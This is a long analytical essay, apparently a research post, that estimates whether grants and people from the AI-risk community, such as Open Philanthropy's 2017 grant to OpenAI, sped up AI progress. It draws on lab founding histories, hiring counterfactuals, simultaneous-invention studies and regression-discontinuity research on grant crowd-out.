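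The method also encourages people to look for alternatives they have missed. An important one missing from the forum discussion is that OpenAI might have given in to Musk. OpenAI says its founders "came close to accepting" his terms in September 2017. After they refused, he proposed moving the lab into Tesla, with an immediate budget of $1 billion. Brockman wrote in his notes that he and Sutskever preferred the non-profit to Tesla, but that choice was easier for a lab with $10 million from Open Philanthropy and more on the way. If the lab had been nearly broke, they might have chosen differently. AI progress could then have been faster, since $1 billion was almost 20 times what OpenAI spent in 2018, or slower, since OpenAI's team did not want to work at Tesla and might have left.

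| What might have happened without the grant | Traces to expect | Traces found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI creates its for-profit arm sooner | Founders link its timing to the cash they have left | They linked it to computing costs; Karnofsky reportedly disliked the plan |
| Other early donors give more | Offers that OpenAI declined or postponed | Musk complained that listed donors had not paid; other donors gave over $50 million later |
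| Musk takes control, or OpenAI joins Tesla | Founders mention other funding as a reason they can refuse | They nearly accepted Musk's terms; when they refused, they objected to his control |
| OpenAI runs out of money | Plans for layoffs, unpaid bills, emergency help | Altman described a very short runway; Hoffman covered salaries |

There is no conclusive evidence for any of the four, but an earlier for-profit arm seems the most likely, mainly because investors were willing and the founders already wanted one. The grant hardly comes up in the published emails and notes, apart from Zilis's remark about Karnofsky and Musk's comment that Moskovitz had "donated but doesn't even show up personally". That could mean the grant mattered little to the founders, but both sides' lawyers were looking for documents about Musk and had no reason to release a discussion of Open Philanthropy's money.

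Moskovitz might also have been involved without the grant. In June 2015 Altman proposed to Musk that five people govern the new lab, including Moskovitz and Bill Gates. If Open Philanthropy had said no in 2017, Altman could have asked Moskovitz for a personal gift.

Participants' accounts of their own importance are a poor guide. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk told the court OpenAI would not exist without him, echoing a text Altman had sent him in February 2023. But Altman was asking Musk to stop attacking the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, testified that he wasn't sure it would "exist as it does today" without Microsoft's investment, according to Courthouse News, but Microsoft was OpenAI's co-defendant. These men were claiming credit or giving it to an ally, whereas Moskovitz was answering an accusation when he said his money had made little difference.

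Better evidence probably exists in private files. The most useful document would be an OpenAI budget from early 2017, before Open Philanthropy agreed to the grant. If it covered the same staff and computing as the budget OpenAI later adopted, Moskovitz's case would be much stronger. If it covered less, the difference would be a direct estimate of what the grant added. Good Ventures' payment dates would show whether it gave the unexplained $20 million in 2018, and the board's minutes might record what Karnofsky said about the for-profit arm. Moskovitz could publish the 2016 messages he reread, although when asked about Karnofsky's influence on the board, he said he wasn't sure what he could legally share.

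## Whether the labs and their people would have emerged anyway

OpenAI already existed when Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million. A bigger claim is that people worried about AI helped create the leading labs by giving their founders money, contacts and a reason to start.

In January 2023, Oliver Habryka wrote that ideas about AI alignment, effective altruism and the rationality community (a related movement devoted to clearer thinking) had played "a pretty substantial role" in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He also thought these ideas had a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines", meaning the dates by which people expect advanced AI. His organisation, Lightcone, was about to close the offices it ran in Berkeley for people working on AI risk. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) reproduces the messages in which he and Pace explained why.

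Habryka's claim is more credible because he was criticising a community he had spent almost a decade building. But he wrote it two months after FTX collapsed, when he was doubting nearly everything the community had done, and he put no figure on the effect. In Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community*, the economist Tyler Cowen agreed that the influence was "truly remarkable" and was much happier about it. He was commenting on Habryka's post, though, so his agreement adds little new evidence.

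In *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, Remmelt (2023) listed the support the labs received besides early money: job recommendations, research training, public intellectuals who took posts at DeepMind, and two conferences where founders met their backers or each other. He suggested starting with the grants because arguments about indirect support quickly become vague.

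Habryka's claim covers both kinds of support. His counterfactual removes a whole community, including its books, friendships and conferences, which no funder could have done by declining a grant. He could be right about the community's effect even if the money made very little difference.

### How the three labs began

DeepMind got its first money through one of those conferences. In 2010 Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had co-founded with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Hassabis then went to a party at Thiel's house and talked to him about chess. Thiel agreed to meet him and his co-founders the next day, according to Business Insider, and later invested about $2.25 million. Other accounts give $1.85 million or $2.3 million.

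Émile Torres, a philosopher who is very critical of the movement, argues in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* that without the summit DeepMind might not have got started, or at least not when it did. Sam Altman has also credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind find funding, although Torres concedes that Altman was partly teasing him.

The summit itself was probably replaceable, since Hassabis said he had prepared for his meeting with Thiel for a year and would surely have found another way to meet him. Thiel's money was harder to replace. According to Blockworks, which draws on the writer Sebastian Mallaby, Thiel's Founders Fund got nearly half of DeepMind in return, and a prominent AI researcher had told Hassabis that his idea was "just nonsense". Founders rarely sell half their company when several investors are competing for it, so DeepMind probably had few other offers.

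But Founders Fund is a venture capital firm, and other investors followed it fairly soon. The fund's stake had fallen to 27% by the time Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, based on the share counts in Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*. LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, lists the venture firm Horizons Ventures, Musk and the entrepreneur Scott Banister among DeepMind's other owners. Tallinn has said that he joined only the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1%, so doc.surf is wrong to put him in the first. His money can't have made much difference to whether DeepMind existed.

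OpenAI's founders were reacting to DeepMind. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. That January, Musk had attended a conference on AI risk organised by the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded. The conference probably gave him useful contacts, but he had been calling AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons since the summer of 2014, after reading a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The community therefore supplied much of OpenAI's motive, though most of the cash came from Musk.

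Anthropic's founders already worked at OpenAI, so they needed few introductions to AI researchers. They did need money, but 21 of 22 venture capital firms turned the company down, according to Anj Midha, a founding investor, in 20VC's *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026). Several of the founders had just built the language model GPT-3. Most of the firms asked what it was, and Anthropic cut its fundraising target from $500 million to $100 million, according to an unofficial summary, Podcast Digest's *The Early Days of Anthropic*.

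This is fairly strong evidence that Tallinn, Moskovitz and the others did not displace eager investors in 2021, but it comes from a man whose own account reflects well on him, and it covers only the firms he approached. If other firms were equally likely to say yes, Anthropic would have needed to approach about 15 more for an even chance that one would agree, which would have taken a few weeks. However, a single venture firm would probably not have invested $100 million in a company with no product.

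FTX's money was even harder to replace. FTX supplied about 86% of the $580 million second round, and Anthropic named two of Bankman-Fried's colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, among the other investors. Anthropic had around 40 employees at the time, and the first round alone came to about $3 million for each of them, so it could have paid its staff for years without FTX, but it could not have bought nearly as much computing. Losing FTX would probably have meant losing about a year of large-scale training, since venture firms arrived in 2023, after ChatGPT had changed their minds.

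| Lab | First money | Introductions | Motive | Who else stood ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2010 | Thiel's Founders Fund | Singularity Summit | Building AGI, with some concern about its risks | Few investors at first, several within three years |
| OpenAI, 2015 | Mostly Musk | Altman's contacts and the 2015 conference | Fear of Google's lead and of AI itself | Company labs for the researchers, few donors for a non-profit |
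| Anthropic, 2021 | Tallinn, Moskovitz, Schmidt and others, then FTX | The founders' own contacts | Distrust of OpenAI's leaders | Few venture firms until 2023 |

The three cases are linked. Without DeepMind, Altman and Musk would have had less reason to start OpenAI, and without OpenAI there would have been no group of colleagues to leave and found Anthropic. If the summit made DeepMind possible, it gets some credit for all three labs, but if DeepMind would have started anyway, the case for the community's influence is much weaker for the other two as well.

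### Rival labs and other offers

Most of the researchers would have worked on AI anyway. In December 2012, Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid against each other for a company whose only employees were Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and two of his students (Cade Metz, *Genius Makers*, 2021). Their program had just won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Google bought the company for $44 million. One of the students, Ilya Sutskever, left Google three years later to co-found OpenAI.

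By the end of 2012, large companies were already paying millions of dollars per researcher, for reasons other than concern about risks to humanity. Google had started its own deep-learning group, Google Brain, in 2011, and Facebook opened a lab in 2013. If OpenAI had never existed, Sutskever would presumably have stayed at Google, with far more computing power than OpenAI could afford in its early years.

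Karnofsky made a similar assumption when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about the 2017 grant. He guessed that another company would otherwise exist and "would be doing similar things", and said OpenAI was probably more interested in AI risk than that company would be. A participant in Remmelt's thread quoted the exchange. On that view, the community affected who led the race more than whether there was one. Karnofsky had recommended the grant, so he had an interest in this answer too.

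Venture capital also became much easier to raise. AI Directory reports that companies started by former DeepMind researchers have raised at least $14 billion since 2021. This is good evidence that a strong team could find investors by the mid-2020s, but weak evidence about 2010 or early 2021, when investors had not yet seen what the labs could sell. The labs that later showed them include those whose emergence without grants is in dispute.

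Google had researchers and money, but it might not have used them in the same way or as quickly. Still, the companies' existence rules out the simplest argument for a large effect, that nobody would have worked seriously on advanced AI without the people who feared it.

### People are harder to replace than money

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave the most specific estimate in reply to Remmelt. He thought that people with effective altruist or longtermist motives who worked at OpenAI had sped up AI by six months to three years, and that the money had sped it up very little. (Longtermists give great weight to the distant future.) He added that his estimate was higher than that of most people he talked to, and that most of these employees worked at OpenAI for reasons other than the 2017 grant.

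Greenblatt did not explain how he arrived at six months or three years. But there is historical evidence for his view that people matter more than money. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), Fabian Waldinger compared German and Austrian university departments that lost scientists to Nazi dismissals with departments that lost buildings to Allied bombs. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output about four times as much as losing 10% of its buildings. The bombed departments recovered after the war, but those that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980.

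That is a loss to the department, though, and the scientists kept working elsewhere. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger, 2014) found that American patenting rose by 31% in the fields of chemists who had fled to the United States. Losing a researcher can badly hurt a lab while the field loses much less, or even gains.

The same problem arises in hiring. Suppose a career adviser persuades Anna to join an AI lab, which would otherwise have given the job to Ben. It's tempting to credit the adviser with everything Anna does there. But the lab would have had Ben's work instead, and both of them have other things they could be doing:

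effect = Anna at the lab − Ben at the lab − Anna elsewhere + Ben elsewhere

The last two terms count only how much more each person would add to AI progress in their other job than whoever would otherwise hold it. Suppose Anna contributes 10 points of AI progress a year at the lab and Ben would have contributed 8.

| What else happens | Calculation | Effect per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anna would have done safety research; Ben leaves AI | 10 − 8 − 0 + 0 | 2 points |
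| Anna would have added 3 points at a rival lab; Ben leaves AI | 10 − 8 − 3 + 0 | −1 point |
| Anna would have done safety research; Ben adds 5 points at a rival lab | 10 − 8 − 0 + 5 | 7 points |
| The lab would have left the job empty | 10 − 0 − 0 + 0 | 10 points |

In the second row, the adviser slightly slows AI down by moving Anna from one lab to another. In the third row, most of the effect comes from Ben, whom the adviser has never met. People who argue about a hire usually know something about Anna but nothing about Ben.

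If the lab has 50 researchers and produces 400 points a year, a gain of 2 points saves it about two days, and a gain of 10 saves nine days. If the whole field moves as fast as the lab, Greenblatt's lower figure of six months requires 200 points, or 100 years of work by people like Anna in the first row. His upper figure requires 600 years of such work, equivalent to filling all 50 research jobs at the lab with people like her for 12 years.

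The upper figure is therefore plausible only if some of these people were much better than their likely replacements, or did something their replacements wouldn't have tried. This may be true of a few. Anthropic said in 2021 that its team had previously worked on GPT-3 and on scaling laws, which predict how models improve with more data and computing power. The next candidate on OpenAI's shortlist is unlikely to have done all of that equally well. But Dario Amodei was already at OpenAI when Open Philanthropy made its grant, so he would have been there without it.

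Habryka suspected that people who think about AGI all day are better than the average AI researcher at making progress towards it. He also considered another explanation, that the community attracts unusually clever people who are open to strange ideas. If so, many of them might have joined AI labs anyway, and the community deserves less credit.

### Job boards and endorsements

Critics often point to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that Open Philanthropy has funded and whose job board has advertised posts at OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose 20 of the invented lab's 50 researchers found their jobs through such a board, and each contributes 10 points a year. Crediting the board with all their work gives it 200 points a year, or six months of the lab's progress. But if 18 of them would have applied anyway, and the other two each contribute 2 points a year more than the runner-up would have, the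 board has added 4 points a year, or about four days of progress.

The labs could help estimate a job board's effect on hiring, because they know whom they nearly hired. A researcher with access to their shortlists could track which runners-up joined rival labs and ask the successful candidates how they had heard of the job. Without such records, a count of hires gives only an upper limit on the board's direct effect.

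A grant can also attract people to the organization it funds. Greenblatt thought the 2017 grant might have done harm mainly by serving as an implicit endorsement of OpenAI, which led effective altruists to take jobs there. This effect could have continued after the money was spent, but it could also have been small, since OpenAI had famous founders and could attract good researchers without a foundation's help.

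Other grants reached the labs less directly. Ben Pace named OpenAI, Anthropic and FTX among the main projects that drew on the community Lightcone was supporting. According to *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, Lightcone got most of its money from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely finances, and some from FTX's charitable fund in 2022. Lightcone's offices cost about $3 million to run in 2022, a tenth of the OpenAI grant, and 500 to 600 people used them over their lifetime.

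If the offices sent even a few exceptional researchers to the labs, that $3 million may have sped up AI more than a direct grant several times as large to a lab would have. But the offices also gave free desks to independent safety researchers, some of whom might otherwise have taken jobs at a lab. Nobody seems to have counted the researchers in either group.

Sometimes the grantmaker's own staff leave for a lab. Joe Carlsmith, who had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019, left for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. Without him, Anthropic might have hired someone who was less worried about AI risk and worked at least as fast. There's no strong reason to think his move sped the company up, whatever it did for Anthropic's safety work.

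### Mechanize

Grants can also pay to train people who later start companies. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had all worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, announced a start-up called Mechanize. Its declared goal was to automate all work in the economy. Open Philanthropy had been Epoch's main funder, so many people who worried about AI risk felt that their side had paid for this.

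The philanthropists had funded Epoch, but Mechanize's money came from private investors, including Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, Patrick Collison, Dwarkesh Patel and Google's Jeff Dean, as Julie Bort reported for TechCrunch in *Famed AI researcher launches controversial startup to replace all human workers everywhere* (2025). Habryka took the news as a sign that Epoch's research had been contributing to work on more capable AI.

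To blame the grants for Mechanize, one would have to show that its founders would not have started something similar without Epoch. Epoch brought them together, gave them a reputation, and gave them several years to study what limits AI progress. Those advantages matter, especially with investors. But the founders were capable researchers with an obvious interest in AI, and by 2025 people like that could easily raise money.

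Mechanize's product also had substitutes. It builds simulated workplaces in which AI models practise tasks such as programming, and by September 2025 larger companies such as Surge and Mercor were selling similar training environments. If Mechanize had not existed, the labs could have bought more from them or built their own. The grants may well have caused the company to exist while bringing the automation of work only slightly closer. The embarrassment was larger than that effect because people could see where the founders had come from but not who would have taken their place.

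Mechanize's founders have argued that individuals have little control over technology. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they pointed out that people often invent the same thing independently at about the same time. They have an interest in believing this, but the observation is much older than their company.

### What simultaneous invention shows

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that once a society has the necessary knowledge and tools, somebody will usually make the next discovery.

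A list of coincidences can't show how common they are, since it leaves out everything that only one person discovered. The sociologist Robert Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber studied 264 cases of multiple discovery and counted the discoverers in each. The historian Derek de Solla Price then noticed, in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), that their counts looked rather like chance. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random. The expected number of apples that exactly *k* people reach for is about

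1,000 × e⁻¹ ÷ k!

| People reaching for the same apple | Price's model | Merton and Barber's cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | Not observable |
| One | 368 | Not counted |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five or more | 4 | 17 |

In this model, 42% of the discoveries that somebody makes have a second discoverer. Merton thought the real figure was much higher. Scientists who hear that a rival has solved a problem usually stop working on it, so many who would have been second discoverers don't appear in the published record. If he was right, most discoveries would still have been made without their first discoverer, though nobody can prove this from that record.

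How long the replacement takes matters more here, and it varies widely. Only 20% of Merton and Barber's cases fell within a single year, while in 34% the discoveries were ten years or more apart. A decade is a long time in AI, so a funder who brought a discovery forward by ten years could hardly dismiss the effect on the grounds that someone would have made the discovery eventually.

However, these gaps can overstate acceleration. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and three botanists reported the same results in 1900. Hardly anyone used Mendel's work in those 34 years, so losing him would have delayed genetics very little. The gaps can also understate acceleration, because the researchers who would have taken longest to make the same discovery are the most likely to give up when they hear that someone else has made it. Those cases never reach the list, so the gaps on it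 are too short.

Economists have tested replacement more directly by studying what happens after leading scientists die early. *Superstar Extinction* (2010), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, followed the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists. After the star's death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, examined whole fields after 452 deaths. The star's collaborators published less in the field, but outsiders entered and published more, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited.

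So the people around a leading researcher may never make up for losing them, while the field as a whole does fairly well, partly by trying different ideas. The effects may well differ in size for AI labs, which need far more money and computing power than most biologists do. But the pattern is a good reason not to assume that a setback to one lab delays AI as a whole by the same amount.

The number of other teams matters a great deal too. Suppose each capable team has roughly a one in ten chance per year of making a particular breakthrough. With *n* teams working independently, the average wait is

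wait in years = 10 ÷ n

With two teams the wait for a breakthrough is five years, and with 20 it is six months. In 2010 few well-funded teams were openly trying to build AGI, so helping to start one could bring a breakthrough forward by years. By 2025 there were many more, and one extra company such as Mechanize would usually matter much less.

This also helps to explain why Habryka and his critics can both sound right. Suppose there are five teams, and three of them exist because of the same community. Removing any one of the three lengthens the wait from two years to two and a half, a delay of six months. Removing all three lengthens it to five years, a delay of three years, which is twice the sum of the three individual delays. A defender of any one of these labs can truthfully say that the other four teams would have made up for most of its absence, but two of those four came from the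 same community.

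## What studies of other grants show about money being replaced

OpenAI got the grant in 2017, and there was no similar organization without one to compare it with. Economists can make such comparisons for other grants because public agencies score hundreds of applicants, reject many of them and keep the records. The grants were easy to replace if the rejected applicants soon found the money elsewhere, and hard to replace if those applicants shrank or closed.

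Agencies try to pick the applicants most likely to succeed, so the winners would probably have done better than the losers even without the money. Comparing all the winners with all the losers therefore doesn't show how much difference the grants made.

### Comparing applicants on either side of the line

Economists address this problem by looking only at applicants close to the funding cutoff, a method called *regression discontinuity*. Suppose a foundation scores several hundred research labs from 0 to 100 and gives $100,000 to every lab that scores 70 or more. Two years later, an economist adds up what each lab has raised from other donors.

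| Labs | Grant | Average raised from other donors |
|---|---|---|
| All winners | $100,000 | $220,000 |
| All losers | None | $90,000 |
| Just above the line (70 to 72) | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Just below the line (67 to 69) | None | $210,000 |

Going by the first two rows, the grant seems to have attracted other donors, since the winners raised $130,000 more from them. But labs that score in the nineties attract donors anyway. A lab with 70 points may differ from a lab with 69 only because one reviewer was in a good mood. Near the line, the winners raised $60,000 *less* from other donors:

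replacement rate = (other money just below − other money just above) ÷ grant = ($210,000 − $150,000) ÷ $100,000 = 60%

This is still slightly too low, because the labs just above the cutoff scored three points higher on average than those just below it. Suppose each extra point normally brings in another $5,000. Without the grant, the labs just above the cutoff would have raised $225,000, so they lost $75,000 of other money and the replacement rate is 75%. In practice, economists fit a line through the results on each side of the cutoff and measure the gap between the two lines at the cutoff.

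At a replacement rate of 75%, a $30 million grant would add $7.5 million to a lab's budget. This added amount is the R in the formula for acceleration. A negative rate would mean that the grant had attracted other money.

Comparing labs just above and just below the funding cutoff works only if the two groups are otherwise alike. They may not be if a reviewer raises a favourite lab's score from 69 to 70 so that it gets funded. The comparison is also misleading if a donor hears that lab A has won a grant and gives to lab B instead. A's other income falls and B's rises, so the economist counts the same gift twice and overstates replacement. This double counting matters little among hundreds of applicants, but it could matter a lot in a field with only a few labs.

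### Whether a grant attracts investors

The US Department of Energy gives research grants to small firms through the Small Business Innovation Research programme. Howell (2019) used the department's rankings of applicants from 1995 to 2013. An earlier paper, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), found that winning a grant raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. These early-stage grants were small, about $150,000 each in the later years.

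Private investors therefore did not simply fund the firms that failed to win grants. Howell (2017) reported in *Financing Innovation* that the effects were stronger for firms that were shorter of money and extended to patents and revenue.

A grant might attract investors because it shows that experts think well of the firm. Howell thought this probably didn't explain her results. Santoleri and co-authors tested this explanation more directly with European grants to small and medium-sized firms. Some firms got an official mark of quality but no money, and they did no better afterwards. That is some evidence against the idea that Open Philanthropy's endorsement brought OpenAI a lot of other money. But a rich donor may be swayed more by another rich donor's foundation than an investor is by an agency's certificate.

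The Department of Energy also gave larger, second-phase grants to firms that had already won one. Howell reports in her NBER research summary, *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, that these had no measurable effect except a small increase in patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. But almost 40% of the first-phase winners hadn't applied for a second grant, and she found signs that the weaker firms were the ones applying. The result therefore doesn't show that a second grant never helps a good firm.

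#### Angel investors

Angel investors put their own money into young companies, as Tallinn did with DeepMind and Anthropic. *The Consequences of Entrepreneurial Finance* (Kerr, Lerner and Schoar, 2011) studied two American angel groups that recorded how much interest their members showed in each company that pitched to them between 2001 and 2006.

Neither group had an official funding cutoff, so the economists looked for one in the data. Tech Coast Angels, in California, funded 17% of companies that interested 15 to 19 members and 38% of those that interested 20 to 24. At CommonAngels, in Boston, the chance of funding jumped once enough members gave a pitch at least 90% of the maximum score. The final sample had 130 companies, half of them above the cutoff. At Tech Coast Angels, where the economists could check, companies above and below the cutoff had similar numbers of employees and had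 asked for similar sums.

Companies that angel investors funded were 21 to 27 percentage points more likely to raise more money later than companies they rejected. That advantage disappeared when Kerr and colleagues compared companies just above and just below the funding cutoff. A critic who points to the money that flowed into OpenAI after 2017 is making the first, simpler comparison, which would have given the wrong answer about the effect of angel funding.

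The companies above the line were still more likely to survive, and they had more employees and patents. Kerr and colleagues suggest that money may not be the main thing these angels provide, since they also give advice and introductions. Karnofsky's board seat and planned weekly visits could have mattered in a similar way, in which case the replacement rate for the money would miss part of the grant's effect.

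But the finding about later finance is weaker than it looks. With 65 companies in each group, a real difference of 15 percentage points would be statistically insignificant more than half the time. The economists also left out companies that withdrew their applications. They had good reasons to, but most of those companies withdrew because venture capital firms had funded them, which makes them the clearest cases of replacement.

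Lerner, Schoar and colleagues (2015), in *The Globalization of Angel Investments*, repeated the exercise with 13 angel groups in 12 countries and 578 borderline companies. This time, being above the line raised the chance of later finance by 16 percentage points, compared with an average of 29%. As a possible explanation, they suggest that American start-ups have more sources of initial funding. If that were the whole explanation, angel funding should have mattered less in countries with more venture capital, but they found no clear sign of this.

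There is a further problem with the 16 points. The line was fuzzy, as it was in the American study, because some companies above it got nothing and some below it got money. To find the effect of the funding itself, one has to divide:

effect of funding = jump in the outcome ÷ jump in the chance of funding

Being above the line raised a company's chance of angel money by 18 to 30 percentage points. If that money alone explained the 16-point rise in later finance, one angel investment would have to raise a company's chance of later finance by 53 points (16 / 0.30) to 89 points (16 / 0.18), which is hard to believe. The companies above the line were probably also somewhat better, or gained from the attention itself. Lerner and colleagues acknowledge that the fuzzy line limits how strongly anyone can interpret their results. I trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

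### Scientists who missed out

Replacement looks much more common among scientists. *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) used every application for a standard research grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2000. A grant of about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. Jacob and Lefgren argue that this is consistent with scientists being able to get money elsewhere when the NIH turns them down.

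However, that is an inference from publications. A laboratory with less money might publish nearly as many papers by choosing cheaper experiments, even if nobody replaces any of the grant money.

*Early-career setback and future career impact* has more direct evidence about money. It compares young scientists who narrowly won NIH grants with others who narrowly missed. The near misses received an average of $290,000 less from NIH over the next five years, but the difference disappeared in the five years after that. The narrow winners also got more money from the National Science Foundation, another large government funder, so the near misses don't seem to have made up the early shortfall there.

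A near miss also made a scientist more likely to disappear permanently from the NIH system, although those who stayed later outperformed the winners. The delay matters for a claim about acceleration even if the money eventually comes. If OpenAI had needed five years to replace the 2017 grant, the money would have arrived in 2022, three years after Microsoft's first investment.

Replacing one scientist's grant is also easier than replacing all the funding from the agency that made it. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) compared whole research areas, using quirks in NIH's rules that gave some areas more money for reasons unrelated to their promise. An extra $10 million led to a net increase of 2.3 private-sector patents. If other funders had fully made up for NIH's gaps, there should have been little or no increase.

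Even if Jacob and Lefgren are right that a rejected scientist usually finds other money, a cut to NIH's whole budget could still do real damage. Similarly, it would have been easier for OpenAI to replace one grant than to replace the money from every donor who worried about AI risk.

### Charities and their other donors

OpenAI was a charity in 2017, so studies of charities are in one respect the closest match. *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?* (Andreoni, Payne and Smith, 2013) studied applicants for British lottery grants. When several charities had the same formal score, the funder had to choose between them on other grounds, which probably had little to do with quality. The economists could therefore treat the choice as almost random. Grants helped the smaller charities last longer and even attracted other income.

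In the working-paper version, Andreoni and colleagues found no crowding out overall. The benefits could last for several years and may have been greater when the grant was seed money.

But Andreoni and Payne, in *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, got a very different answer when they followed more than 8,000 charities over time. Each dollar of government grants reduced a charity's other income by about 72 cents, mainly because charities with a grant put less effort into fundraising rather than because donors decided they were no longer needed.

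This fits Moskovitz's account of 2017, in which the grant let OpenAI put off raising money from investors. If the 72% rate applied to OpenAI, the $30 million would have added $8.4 million to its budget, or about two months of spending at the 2018 rate. If the British results applied, it would have added at least $30 million.

### Whether young and cash-poor applicants are harder to replace money for

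The studies only roughly fit a pattern in which established applicants can always replace a grant with other money and young, poor ones never can.

| Study | Applicants | Did other money replace the grant? |
|---|---|---|
| Howell | Small energy firms, first grant | No, it attracted investors |
| Andreoni and colleagues | British charities | Not overall, and small ones attracted other income |
| *Early-career setback* | Young scientists | Not for about five years |
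| Lerner and colleagues | Start-ups that applied to angel groups in 12 countries | Apparently not |
| Kerr and colleagues | American start-ups | Possibly, since later finance was similar |
| Jacob and Lefgren | Scientists seeking standard NIH grants | Probably, for the most part |
| Andreoni and Payne | Charities with government grants | About 72% |

The best support comes from comparisons within a single study. Howell found larger effects for firms short of money, and Andreoni and colleagues found larger effects for small charities. In each study, the applicants applied to the same funder under the same rules. Comparing results across studies is less useful because an energy firm and a medical researcher differ in many ways besides age and wealth.

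The American start-ups are harder to explain, because they were young and short of cash, yet those just below the cutoff seem to have raised later money about as often as those just above it. The state of the market may explain this better than the companies' age. Cohen (2026), in an overview of the US small-business grants, describes private markets for energy technology as thin, with high technical uncertainty and long development times, whereas a software start-up in California could pitch to another investor the following week. Being young and short of cash is probably just a rough sign of whether anyone else is willing to fund a company, which is what matters.

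### Where OpenAI fits

On its finances alone, OpenAI in 2017 looked like the applicants who struggle to replace a grant. It was a young non-profit with little cash and no shares to offer investors.

Unlike most small energy firms, OpenAI had the contacts of a much more established organisation. Its donors included Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman, and investors were interested by early 2018. It also spent far more than the small charities that gained most from British lottery grants.

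The more willing investors already were to fund OpenAI, the less the grant could have added. In Howell's result, a grant roughly doubles a firm's chance of venture capital, from 10% to 19%, but a 90% chance cannot double. A rough way to apply the result to OpenAI is to use odds, which rise by a factor of about 2.1 when the chance goes from 10% to 19%. If OpenAI's chance of finding investors without the grant was 50%, the same factor raises it to 68%. If the chance was already 90%, it rises to 95%.

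The answer may also differ between installments. In 2017 OpenAI would have struggled to replace the first $10 million, much like a small charity or a young energy firm. By the end of 2018, with investors' money on the way, it could have replaced the last installment much more easily. No study gives a replacement rate for a charity about to become a company, but my guess is that other money would eventually have replaced more than half of the grant, with the first installment the least likely to be replaced in time.

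### How far the averages carry over

These studies are more useful for estimating replacement than for estimating progress. They measure replacement in dollars for every kind of applicant, but they measure progress in publications, patents or years of survival, which don't convert into months of AI development. At Jacob and Lefgren's rate, $30 million buys about 18 additional papers, and at Azoulay and colleagues' rate, it buys about seven patents. Neither number shows whether any of those papers or patents would have led to GPT-3.

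The grants in these studies were also much smaller than the one to OpenAI, which was about 200 times the size of one of Howell's early awards. A grant that large might discourage other donors, who could reasonably assume that the lab had enough money.

Regression discontinuity also leaves out the applicants most like OpenAI. It estimates the effect on applicants a funder nearly rejected. Kerr and colleagues dropped the 44 companies that most interested the members of Tech Coast Angels, because those companies were too far above the cutoff to compare with any others. To handle runaway successes among the rest, they counted every company with more than 100 employees as having 100, so a company that grew to several thousand people would look the same in their data as a mid-sized software firm.

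If one start-up in 1,000 turns into something like OpenAI, a sample of 130 has an 88% chance of including none. The average effect measured in the sample could then be close to zero even if early money makes an enormous difference to those rare companies.

OpenAI's later success doesn't show whether the averages overstate or understate how easily it could have replaced the grant. An exceptional lab may find it easier to replace a grant because other funders can see its promise. Vicarious kept finding investors who liked its story, and OpenAI had a better one. But investors often fail to recognise exceptional companies early on, as the 21 venture firms that turned down Anthropic did. If OpenAI's other backers had made the same mistake in 2017, the grant would have been harder to replace than the average one, and losing it would have set OpenAI back by far more than a few papers.

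## From one lab's head start to the speed of the whole field

Suppose the 2017 grant saved OpenAI from a delay of several months. Google and DeepMind were working on AI too, so the field may have gained less time than OpenAI did. Or it may have gained more, if OpenAI's later success pushed its rivals to move faster.

### The leader and the runner-up

Imagine that without a grant the leading lab would reach some result *d* months late. The next lab would get there *r* months after the leader's original date. The first arrival of that result then moves by

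field's delay = the smaller of *d* and *r*

Say the leader would have finished a model in January but is delayed by a year, so *d* is 12. A rival is due to finish a similar model in May, so *r* is 4. The first model then appears in May, so the field has lost four months.

| Leader's delay (*d*) | Runner-up's gap (*r*) | Field's delay | Share of the delay passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4 months | 4 months | One third |
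| 3 months | 4 months | 3 months | All |
| 12 months | 24 months | 12 months | All |
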